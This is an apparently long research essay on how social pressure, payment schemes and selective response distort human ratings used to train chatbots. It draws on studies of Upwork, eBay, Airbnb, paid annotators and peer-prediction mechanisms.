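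Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 people each do a task on a text-based computer and then rate how well it had performed. Those who answered on the same computer gave it better ratings than those who answered on an identical computer or on paper. The researchers attributed this to people applying social rules to computers out of habit, without believing that the machine has feelings. Each group had about ten people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

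People may have lost this habit. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated one of the founding experiments of this research and found that participants did not treat a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that people may treat a technology as human only while it is new.

Other experiments have found that people feel less social pressure from a computer than from a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. *It's only a computer* (2014), a paper on clinical interviews, argues that people are less afraid of revealing things about themselves to a virtual interviewer.

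These findings compare a computer with a person, whereas Nass and colleagues' politeness experiment compared a computer that asks about itself with a neutral way of asking. The results don't contradict each other, because people could be less polite to a computer than to a person and still be more polite to it than to a paper form.

Tourangeau (2001) discusses whether human-like features in a computer questionnaire could bring back the embarrassment that computers were supposed to remove. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2003) tested photographs of a researcher, personal messages and different recorded voices, and found that they had little effect on answers about sex and drugs.

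None of these experiments used a modern chatbot. A chatbot that converses fluently and seems friendly is much more like a person than a text-based computer of the 1990s, so the courtesy could return. But many people now use chatbots every day, and if Heyselaar is right about novelty, the courtesy should wear off. A developer could test whether users are still courteous by randomly showing some of them a rating request in the chatbot's own reply and others the same request on a plain separate page.

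### Harm to the person rated

A freelancer can lose work because of a bad rating. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studies such ratings on a large online labour market, which *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) identifies as Upwork. After each job, employers publicly rate the freelancer from one to five stars on six points, such as skill and communication. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016.

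Ratings may have risen because freelancers got better. In reputation inflation, ratings rise because raters lower their standards, and detecting it requires another measure of their satisfaction. From April 2013, the site also asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project, which gave the researchers such a measure. The site told employers that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see their answers.

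| Would hire again (confidential) | Share of employers | Of these, gave 4 stars or more in public | Of these, gave more than 4.75 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28% | 15.7% |

About 15% of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", and half of them still gave four stars or more in public. Employers who were satisfied in private almost never gave bad ratings in public.

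The two questions cover different things, so some of the mismatch may come from honest answers. An employer could think a freelancer skilled and punctual but still prefer to try somebody else next time. From June 2014 the site asked for a confidential score from 0 to 10 instead. Over the following months this score fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly, which is harder to explain by the difference between the questions.

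To cover a longer period, Filippas and colleagues used the comments that employers wrote with their star ratings. They trained a model on early comments to predict the rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. The later comments were more positive, but not by enough to explain the rise in ratings. The researchers estimate that lower standards caused more than half of the increase over six years. The true share is higher if employers' comments also became kinder without an improvement in the work.

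In March 2015 the site began showing each freelancer's average confidential score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. The scores began to rise, while the comments hardly changed. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments widened by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.14 when the researchers compared each employer with their own earlier ratings.

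That is a small shift on a ten-point scale, but it helps separate reluctance to harm a freelancer from fear of retaliation. Freelancers still couldn't identify their critics, so fear of a personal response should have remained low, but a low score could now lose them work. This suggests that many employers were reluctant to do harm, and Filippas and colleagues attribute the pressure to that motive. Two other explanations are possible: freelancers may have asked for high scores now that they had a reason to, and some employers may not have trusted the anonymity. In a survey by the site, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating.

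The gap kept widening after the change, by about 0.011 points a month. Filippas and colleagues calculate that at this rate the average would reach the maximum in about seven years, and the score would then contain very little information. A straight-line projection that long is speculative, and they expect the increase to slow as the average nears the maximum.

### A model of when raters lie

Filippas and colleagues also give a simple rule for when an employer who received bad work will praise it anyway:

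b ≤ c × Δw

Here b is the benefit the employer gets from being honest, Δw is the pay that the freelancer loses through a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss that comes back to the employer through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. The loss of pay depends on how much other employers learn from a rating:

Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − p × k²)

In this formula, θ is the share of freelancers who are good, q_H and q_L are the chances that good and weak freelancers do a job well, k is the share of all jobs that go badly, and p is the share of employers who report bad jobs honestly.

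Suppose half of the freelancers are good and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time, so 30% of jobs go badly. If every employer is honest, a bad rating costs the freelancer 0.19 of the value of a successful job, and an employer for whom honesty is worth 0.05 will lie if c is at least 0.26. If no employer is honest, a good rating means less, so a bad rating costs only 0.13, and the same employer will lie only if c is at least 0.375.

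According to this formula, an honest rating leads to a smaller loss of pay as false praise spreads. The model can therefore explain why ratings are higher than they should be, but not why they keep rising. The 2019 paper's argument that ratings climb steadily assumes instead that the loss grows.

Filippas and colleagues also give a better explanation in words, which relies on a scale with more than two grades. A rating of four does no harm when most freelancers have three or four stars, but it looks like a warning once nearly everyone has five. An employer who wants to spare the freelancer then has to give a five. The same thing has happened on taxi apps. In early 2017 nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago received five stars, and passengers widely understood anything less to be a bad rating. As in Kuran's account, how hard it is to be honest depends on what others say in public.

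### Retaliation on eBay

Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating at once. A buyer who left a bad rating first could get one back. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, looked for this kind of retaliation in about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. The two ratings were much more closely correlated when the seller rated second (0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). When both sides left a bad rating, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating after receiving one typically did so in less than a day.

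Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of cases where both sides left ratings, but the threat of it may have kept many more buyers from complaining. In a sample of American transactions, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. Dellarocas and Wood (2008) inferred from the pattern of missing ratings that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. That estimate depends on their assumptions, and a mildly dissatisfied buyer may not have wanted to complain.

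In 2007 eBay, which Bolton and colleagues had advised, added a second set of ratings. Buyers could give a seller one to five stars on points such as delivery speed. The seller saw only averages and couldn't rate the buyer in the same way. eBay also kept the old public ratings, so comparing the two sets shows how often buyers rated the same seller differently in each.

Among buyers whose star ratings averaged about one, 15% still left a positive public rating, as did 30% of those whose stars averaged about two. Sellers responded to a negative public rating with one of their own 47% of the time, but they gave a negative rating only 0.4% of the time when a buyer combined the lowest stars with a positive public rating. Some of these buyers may have misread the star scale, but the difference in risk gave others a good reason to hide what they thought.

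Averages of one or two stars made up just under 2% of the total, so these hidden complaints were at most about 0.6% of ratings. Public ratings barely changed after the reform. If fear of sellers badly distorted eBay's ratings, most of the distortion must have come from buyers who left no rating.

Bolton and colleagues used a laboratory market to test whether less retaliation makes ratings more useful. Sellers sold goods by auction over 60 rounds and chose after each sale how much of the promised quality to deliver. Under rules like eBay's old ones, a seller with ten more positive ratings than negative had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality. The chance was about 80% both when the two ratings stayed hidden until the end and when buyers could give additional one-sided ratings.

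Reciprocity also helps by getting people to leave ratings. On eBay, sellers rated 87% of buyers who had already rated them and 51% of those who had not. Both sides left a rating in 64% of transactions, compared with the 49% that Bolton and colleagues would expect if each side had decided independently. On Amazon's German marketplace, where in effect only buyers could rate, buyers left ratings after about 41% of sales, according to a small survey of sellers. Removing all social expectation could therefore reduce reporting error but increase selection error. In 2008 eBay tried to keep the benefit of reciprocity by allowing sellers to leave only positive ratings.

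### Hiding both reviews until both are written

Another way to prevent retaliation is to publish the two ratings simultaneously. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, started doing this in 2005. Over the following 21 months, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests that people stopped copying each other. The average rating didn't change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings.

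Airbnb tested the same idea in a randomised experiment in May and June 2014. Some hosts and guests could read the other side's review as soon as it was posted. For the rest, reviews stayed hidden until both people had written one or the review period had ended. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, report that hiding reviews reduced the share of five-star ratings from guests from 74% to 73%. The share of guests' reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%.

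According to Holtz and Fradkin, the average rating guests gave hosts fell by 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star, but the number of one-star ratings fell by 31%. Both results make sense if some of the earlier one-star ratings were revenge for a bad review from the host, while other guests had been holding back mild criticism. Retaliation would then have lowered some ratings and fear of it raised others, so the average would hide much of the change.

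Hiding the reviews also led more people to write one, partly because they were curious to read what the other side had written. The changes may therefore reflect a different mix of reviewers as well as greater honesty. Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that the more critical reviews reduced adverse selection, in which customers end up with bad listings because they cannot tell them from good ones.

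Such a small effect could mean that most guests had already been honest. But the rule removed only the risk of a retaliatory review. A guest who liked the host could still be reluctant to hurt the host's business, and published reviews still showed the guest's name. The experiment provides little evidence of how much these concerns affected reviews.

### Which costs apply to chatbots

The experiments on freelancers, eBay and Airbnb measured how people rate other people. How far their results apply to chatbots has to be inferred, and probably depends on whether people use the chatbot for ordinary information searches, for work or for companionship.

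An ordinary chatbot doesn't lose pay when a user clicks thumbs-down, so it is more like a product than a freelancer. Filippas and colleagues note that ratings of products such as films show no inflation, and are lower and more varied than ratings of people. This is a reason to expect little false praise from users who ask for a recipe or a line of code.

A user who knows that a chatbot is software may still feel uncomfortable about criticising one that apologises or sounds hurt. Filippas and colleagues cite a study by Proserpio and Zervas, which found that fewer people left bad reviews on a travel site after hotels began replying to them, although the hotels had not improved. Those reviewers could expect a reply from a real person, so the effect on chatbot users is likely to be smaller. If users are politer when rating a warm answer than a blunt one, perhaps because of a friendly goodbye,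 a developer's comparison of the two will favour the warm answer. Politeness that raised every rating equally would not affect the comparison.

Users are unlikely to fear retaliation from the chatbot, but they may worry about who else can see a rating. Most people rate while logged in, and a rating may draw a company's attention to the conversation it came from. Someone who has asked about an illness or a debt might prefer not to rate the answer, whatever they thought of it. This would mainly cause selection error, because sensitive subjects would get fewer ratings. The graduates who were more honest on a web form had no interviewer but were not necessarily anonymous, so removing the listener may help even if the user's name remains.

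The risk is more concrete at work. If an employer buys a chatbot and monitors how staff use it, a bad rating may look like resistance to management's decision. Employees could then praise a tool they find useless, and since each sees only the others' praise, the tool may seem more popular than it is. In a team that fears for its jobs, a good rating might instead look disloyal. The labour market study suggests that hiding raters' names from the rated party is not enough if the scores still have consequences that raters want to avoid. An employee might, for example, avoid giving a bad rating that could lead the firm to cancel a tool a colleague depends on.

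People who are attached to an AI companion may also withhold criticism because they fear that complaints will lead the company to change or withdraw it. Out of loyalty and self-interest, they may give high ratings to protect it even when a particular answer was poor. A confidential form would not remove this motive, because the company would still act on the combined ratings. After an update, the same attachment could lead users to give undeserved low ratings if they hope to get the old version back. In either case, the developer would record a wish about the companion's future as a judgement of one answer.

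## Paid raters who can lose pay for their answers

Professional raters risk losing pay or future work, so they have a reason to say what their employer expects. How strong that reason is depends on how companies recruit, pay and check them.

### How companies make preference data

AI companies usually buy ratings through contractors. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 of these intermediaries.

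Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project in detail. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared over 40,000 pairs of AI answers. The contractor Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding questions, and a company called Translated supplied those for other languages. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and coding raters needed experience as software engineers.

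Three to five people judged each pair, following written guidelines. They chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and had to justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. They couldn't call a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

Nvidia then kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each pair of answers. It dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, or if anyone had called both answers invalid. Suppose five raters give −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The filter keeps 2, 2 and 3, which looks like a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five raters preferred the first.

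A pair with five valid ratings can never fail this disagreement test, because at least three of the five must fall on the same side of the scale, and ratings on one side differ by at most two points. Agreement in the finished data was very high, at 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the filter, strict recruitment and the removal of underperforming raters.

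The contractor may also influence the ratings. Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's more often called one answer only slightly better. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give firmer verdicts. But Translated's raters may have had easier questions, on which the answers differed less.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a chatbot model for businesses, describes a different procedure. Raters score two answers separately. If the scores differ and the better answer gets less than full marks, the rater has to improve it. Raters who want to avoid the extra work therefore have a reason to score the answers equally or give the better one full marks. Cohere leaves ties out of its preference data, so a false tie only removes a comparison, but undeserved full marks exaggerate how much better the winning answer is.

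Companies have selected raters for agreement since the early days of RLHF, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, published in 2022. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic instead chose people who wrote well, on the theory that they would also judge answers better.

### Pay, time limits and rejected work

Pay varies widely. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A contractor typically paid raters $100 to $150 an hour for *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how experts judge legal work.

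Ordinary data workers earn far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the US labour union Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 American data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of them spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce the median wage to about $13.60 an hour.

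Some employers set an estimated time for each task. More than half of the workers with such estimates said the times were often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents regularly received tasks they had too little training for. A union survey may attract people with grievances, so these shares could be lower in the industry as a whole. But a rater with too little time or training has to guess, and the safest guess is the answer a reviewer is likely to accept.

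In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), outside workers earned a fixed amount for each conversation they edited, while the company's own staff earned an hourly wage. The researchers acknowledge that paying by the piece rewards quantity and can reduce quality. Staff did most of the reviewing and could reject the outside workers' edits. One reviewer rejected a conversation because it contained "no edits at all", so an outside worker who thought a text needed no changes had a reason to change something anyway.

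Rejections can also disqualify workers from future jobs. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 study of AI-assisted labelling, recruited only people whose past approval rating on the site Prolific was at least 95%. Someone with 40 completed tasks still qualifies after two rejections, but a third rejection lowers their rating to 92.5% and makes them ineligible. Complaining can be risky too. SOMO cites media reports from September 2025 that workers who helped improve Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions.

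*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and concluded that workers in insecure jobs comply with the client rather than give their honest judgement, to avoid financial penalties. It is much less clear how often this happens or how many labels it changes.

### When the best answer is the expected one

Suppose a company pays a rater $1 if their rating matches that of one randomly chosen colleague, and nothing otherwise. A rater dislikes an answer but expects 70% of colleagues to approve it. The rater can expect to earn an average of 70 cents by approving it and 30 cents by disapproving, so they would give up 40 cents by rating honestly.

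A company might think it fairer to compare each rater with the majority of several colleagues. That makes honesty more expensive:

| Payment depends on matching | Average pay for approving | Average pay for disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| One colleague | 70 cents | 30 cents |
| The majority of three | 78 cents | 22 cents |
| The majority of nine | 90 cents | 10 cents |

If the 30% who dislike the answer all make this calculation, the company records unanimous approval.

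Economists and computer scientists use the term "output agreement" for a scheme that pays raters when their answers match those of other raters. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes it as a disguised guessing game. If the task is to label a picture of an Iberian lynx, a rater who recognises the species is better off writing "lynx", because few colleagues will know the full name. The scheme therefore penalises raters for special knowledge as well as for unusual taste.

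*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that raters can still profit from answering honestly when they believe their own view is the most common among their colleagues. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so some dissenters will answer honestly because they wrongly think their view is the most common. The scheme mainly discourages honesty in raters who know they are in the minority, such as someone who likes short answers but has learned that colleagues prefer long ones. Raters could also all earn the maximum by agreeing to approve everything, as *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) points out.

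Perhaps few companies pay this crudely. Nvidia discarded unusual ratings, which is different from refusing to pay for them, but a contractor whose client discards such ratings has a reason to stop hiring the people who give them. Raters don't respond to every incentive, though. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by AI, and extra pay for the top performers made no meaningful difference to the quality of their work. A bonus that most people don't expect to win may matter less to them than the threat of losing their job.

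### Questions with known answers

A company can instead mix "golden questions", whose answers it already knows, into the raters' work and pay a bonus for getting them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses how well this works when raters adjust their effort to the payment scheme.

They describe a rater's effort by a number θ between 0 and 1. In one version of their model, the rater judges a pair carefully with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. If a careful rater would choose answer A with probability p, then

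P(rater chooses A) = θ × p + (1 − θ)/2

If p is 90%, a fully committed rater chooses A 90% of the time, and one who is careful half the time chooses it 70% of the time. The company can't observe θ, so it estimates θ from the golden questions. Every rater gets a base payment, and raters whose estimated θ passes a test also get a bonus.

Luck always plays some part in who passes, but more golden questions should reduce it. If raters' effort were fixed, the variance of the result (pass or fail) would fall exponentially as the number of questions n increased. The main theorem shows that it falls far more slowly when raters respond to the scheme. Under the best scheme that gets raters to put in the effort the company wants, the variance falls in proportion to

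1/√(n × log n)

Going from 10 golden questions to 100 therefore reduces it only about 4.5-fold, because a more reliable test lets raters work less hard. Someone who is sure to pass can ease off until they are only just likely to pass, and luck matters again near the pass mark. Paying a small amount for each correct golden answer makes pay less random, with a variance proportional to 1/n, but gives the company less control over how hard people work.

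Liu and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred golden questions, because raters can learn to recognise a small set. The questions should look like ordinary ones and have answers that are almost certain.

In a test on Prolific, 90 people each saw nine pairs of AI answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The golden questions looked like all the others for half of the participants and contained an instruction such as "please select Response 2" for the rest.

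| | Passed both golden questions | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions that looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Golden questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The percentages show accuracy on the other seven pairs. The accuracy gap between good and bad raters was 11 points with ordinary-looking questions and 7 with instructions, but with so few people, the four-point difference could easily be chance. The comparison is also flawed because one instruction told people to choose an answer that explained how to humiliate an ex-partner on social media over one that advised against it. A careful person who followed the main task and chose the safer answer would have failed the check. Since everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment shows that golden questions help identify good raters but not that they make people try harder.

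### Why golden questions work poorly for taste

If nearly all careful people give the same answer, a wrong answer suggests carelessness. Suppose a careful rater answers each golden question correctly 98% of the time, and the bonus requires nine correct answers out of ten. About 98% of careful raters would earn the bonus, compared with 1% of those who pick at random.

If the questions are about style, a careful rater might agree with the official answer only 60% of the time because tastes differ. In that case, just 5% of careful raters pass. If careful people are evenly split, p is 50%, the formula gives 50% for every value of θ, and the questions contain no information about effort. Liu and colleagues give the example of two similar answers to "What is the history of the bed?", neither of which is clearly better.

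A company could choose matters of taste on which most people agree, but this brings back the pressure to conform. Liu and colleagues select as golden questions the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. Raters who fail on a pair that differs in accuracy are probably careless, but some who fail on a pair that differs in tone may have tastes that the old model did not learn. In that case, the bonus pays new raters to agree with earlier ones.

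In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied a scheme that compares a rater's work with a trusted expert's at random and pays unconditionally the rest of the time. They proved that it gives stronger incentives than many schemes that compare raters with one another, and needs fewer expert judgements. This makes it a cheap way to reward accuracy on factual questions, but on questions of taste it rewards raters for guessing what the expert likes.

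### Paying for honesty without known answers

Peer prediction schemes are payment rules meant to reward honesty when nobody knows the right answer. They base each person's pay on other people's reports, but in a more sophisticated way than paying for matching answers. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents one for choices between two items, the kind of data RLHF uses.

Their scheme combines a bonus and a penalty. Suppose a rater compares answers A and B, while one colleague compares A with a third answer, C, and another compares B with C. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. A rater who chooses A gets a $1 bonus if the second colleague prefers C to B, and pays a $1 penalty if the first prefers C to A. If C beats B 70% of the time and A 40% of the time, choosing A earns 30 cents on average and choosing B loses 30 cents. Raters who always click the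 first answer earn nothing on average, because the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

This works only if raters treat their own preference as the best available evidence of how others will choose. A rater who prefers B but knows that most people prefer A still earns more by choosing A, just as under output agreement.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to solve this by also asking raters to predict what others will say. An answer then earns

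log(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

so it scores well if it is more common than people expected, even if it is a minority view. Suppose 30% of raters disapprove of an answer, and the average prediction was 20%. Disapproving earns log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and approving earns log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Honesty pays here because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so each rater expects their own view to turn out more common than the group predicts. The proof assumes many raters who start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and who each treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. It also assumes that the other raters answer honestly. Peer prediction schemes share this last assumption, and *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification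 via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that under the original peer prediction scheme, dishonest strategies often pay more than honesty if everyone adopts them.

Most schemes also assume that raters care only about their average earnings. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that honesty may not be the best choice for a rater who values money differently. For example, a rater who needs a certain score to keep the job might accept lower average earnings for a better chance of reaching that score. The researchers offer a scheme that avoids this problem for questions with two possible answers.

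Lehmann reviewed more than 25 truth-telling schemes and found the evidence for them too weak to recommend using them yet. Most are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive can't change what they do. One of the more promising results comes from an experiment by Karger and co-authors (2021) with 1,284 people. Participants who learned that they would earn the most by predicting what highly skilled forecasters would say made more accurate forecasts than those with no such incentive. Guessing what an expert thinks is a good way to get closer to the truth in forecasting, because a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, but on a matter of taste it only replaces the rater's opinion with the expert's.

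Researchers have also applied peer prediction to AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict the answer of a third. Models trained on these scores don't need to understand the scoring rule, which avoids the main practical obstacle to using peer prediction with people.

### Deciding whose ratings to keep

Companies can also try to improve their data by removing unreliable raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking whether raters answer equivalent questions the same way. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that inconsistent raters tend to err in the same direction, since random errors would mostly cancel out.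 Unlike a test of agreement with other raters, a consistency check does not penalise a stable minority opinion. But a rater who always guesses what the majority will say may also look consistent.

A Pew Research Center test shows the risk of removing the wrong people. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) compared three ways to remove "bogus" respondents, who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. The data came from 11,114 American adults who had signed up to take online surveys.

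The first method used trap questions, like the absurd statement in the Lebanese course evaluations. When asked whether they had visited the International Space Station, 10% of people said yes. The second was a commercial screening system that checked for careless answers and technical signs of fraud. The third method was to ask people for their names and addresses and keep only those found in a national voter database.

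| | No screening | Trap questions | Commercial screening | Voter database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of the answer shown first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Many of the 15 questions were about uncommon characteristics, so hardly any honest person would say yes to ten of them. Trap questions removed almost everyone who did, but this result is partly guaranteed, because the traps catch people who say yes too readily. The first answer's advantage also fell, which is better evidence that the traps worked because it has nothing to do with saying yes.

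Matching people to the voter database made the data worse. Among those who agreed to give their name and address, 12% said yes to at least ten questions, compared with 3% of those who refused. Many careful people apparently withheld their details for privacy, while people who say yes to everything also agreed to this request. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a voter record, though these may have belonged to someone else. Selecting people for compliance can therefore increase the share of careless answers.

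Bogus respondents may also tend towards praise. When asked in an open-ended question what politicians should know about people's lives, 2% of all respondents wrote things like "Excellent quality" or "Good service", as if they were reviewing a product. Someone who rated chatbot answers this way would add approval unrelated to the answers.

Some rating platforms also require workers to accept checks on their identity and behaviour. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 about identity checks and screen monitoring on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance raters. Scale AI rejected the allegations, and regulators had not found any wrongdoing by early November. Such checks may stop people from using false identities or several accounts, but could also drive away careful raters who object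 to being watched. This effect may be smaller than in Pew's survey because raters who need the income may feel they have to accept the checks, whereas people in Pew's survey could refuse to give their details and carry on.

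## What pressured answers do to a reward model

How badly false ratings mislead a reward model depends less on how many there are than on which answers attract them. Suppose a chatbot can reply to a message with a blunt answer, A, or a warm one, B. If everyone gave their private view, 70% would approve of A and 60% of B, so the developer should train the chatbot towards A. Different kinds of distortion change what the developer sees:

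| | Approval of A | Approval of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private views | 70% | 60% | A |
| A third of raters click without reading | 73% | 67% | A |
| Many dissatisfied raters are polite about B | 71.5% | 76% | B |
| Only volunteers rate | 37% | 27% | A |

The volunteers' figures are the least accurate, but they put A ahead by about the right margin. The polite ratings look more plausible but favour the worse answer.

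### Careless approval

Let p be the share of users who privately approve of an answer. If a share λ of raters don't read it and click thumbs-up with probability q whatever it contains, then

observed approval = (1 − λ)p + λq

If λ is 0.33, roughly the share of careless forms in the Lebanese course evaluations, and q is 0.8, A's approval is 0.67 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.80, or 73%. That is up from 70%, and B's approval rises from 60% to 67%. Both rise because careless raters approve more often than attentive ones. As with careless course ratings, the gap shrinks by a third, from 10 points to 6.7, but A stays ahead.

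The developer can make up for the smaller gap with more ratings. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − λ)², or 2.2. For a 90% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 470 honest ratings of each answer, or about 980 if a third are careless. (That is slightly less than 2.2 times as many, because approval rates closer to 100% fluctuate less.)

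Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach a similar result for choices between two answers. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a chatbot on such choices without a separate reward model. If chance reverses a share ε of the choices, their upper limit on the error of a corrected version of DPO is proportional to

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of quantities the model has to learn and n is the number of comparisons. Someone who picks at random chooses the wrong answer half the time, so a λ of 0.33 corresponds to an ε of 0.165. Keeping the error constant then takes 2.2 times as many comparisons, as before.

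Random errors can still do harm when data are limited. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in reversed preferences can reduce a trained model's performance by 30%.

Careless rating preserves the ranking of two answers only if it affects both equally. Suppose answer A is short, everyone reads it, and 70% approve. Answer B is so long that a third of raters skip it, and 90% of those who skip it click thumbs-up anyway. If 60% of those who read B approve, its observed approval is also 70%. If slightly more people skip B, it ranks above A, even though nobody is approving out of politeness.

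### Approval that depends on the answer

Politeness affects only people who dislike an answer. If a share s of them approve anyway, then

observed approval = p + s(1 − p)

Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with a blunt answer, A, and 60% with a warm one, B. Let s be the share of dissatisfied users who approve anyway, and suppose it is 0.05 for A and 0.40 for B, because people find it harder to criticise something friendly. A's approval is then 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 71.5%, and B's is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40, or 76%, so B gets more approval even though it satisfies fewer users.

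The flip occurs where B's observed approval equals A's:

0.60 + 0.40s = 0.715

This gives an s of 0.2875, so B gets the higher approval rate once about 29% of the people who dislike it approve anyway. The closer the two answers are in quality, the smaller this share needs to be. If B's true approval were 68%, an s of 11% would be enough.

With s at 0.40 for both answers, A would get 82% and B 76%, so equal politeness would leave the order intact.

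Collecting more ratings only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. With 100 ratings of each answer, B ranks higher about three quarters of the time, and with 1,000, about 99% of the time.

An s as high as 0.40 does occur between people. Half of the Upwork employers who privately would not rehire a freelancer still gave at least four stars in public. Chatbot users probably have less reason to be polite. But a developer can't rule out the problem from the ratings alone, because B's 76% would look the same if 76% of users really liked it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a related result, that in one formal model of bias an observer who only watches people's actions can't tell a biased user from an unbiased one in different circumstances. To estimate s, a developer would have to run an experiment that changes the pressure.

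### When only volunteers rate

Voluntary ratings avoid most of this politeness but bring in selection error. If satisfied users rate with probability a and dissatisfied users with probability d, then

observed approval = ap / (ap + d(1 − p))

Suppose 0.1% of satisfied users and 0.4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Of 100,000 people who see answer A, 70,000 like it and leave 70 thumbs-up, while 30,000 dislike it and leave 120 thumbs-down. Its approval rate among those who left ratings is therefore 37% (70 of 190), although 70% of all the people who saw it liked it.

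B's approval appears as 27%, so A is still ahead. As with dropout, unequal response multiplies the odds of approval by a constant, here a quarter. A score based on the logarithm of the odds, like the Bradley–Terry score, falls by the same amount for both answers, so the gap between them doesn't change.

The ranking of A and B can reverse if an answer affects who rates it. If B's warmth doubles the share of its satisfied users who rate it from 0.1% to 0.2%, B's observed approval rises to 43%, above A's. This is realistic, since users of Meta's chatbot often gave a heart to say goodbye.

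### Weighting by the chance of a response

Statisticians correct for uneven response by giving more weight to people who were less likely to respond. If one satisfied user in 1,000 leaves a rating, each thumbs-up stands for 1,000 people. With thumbs-up counted as 1 and thumbs-down as 0, the estimate is

estimated approval = (1/N) × Σ (rating / probability of responding)

where N is the number of people who saw the answer and the sum covers those who rated it. For A, the 70 thumbs-up become 70 / 0.001, or 70,000, which is the correct 70% of 100,000.

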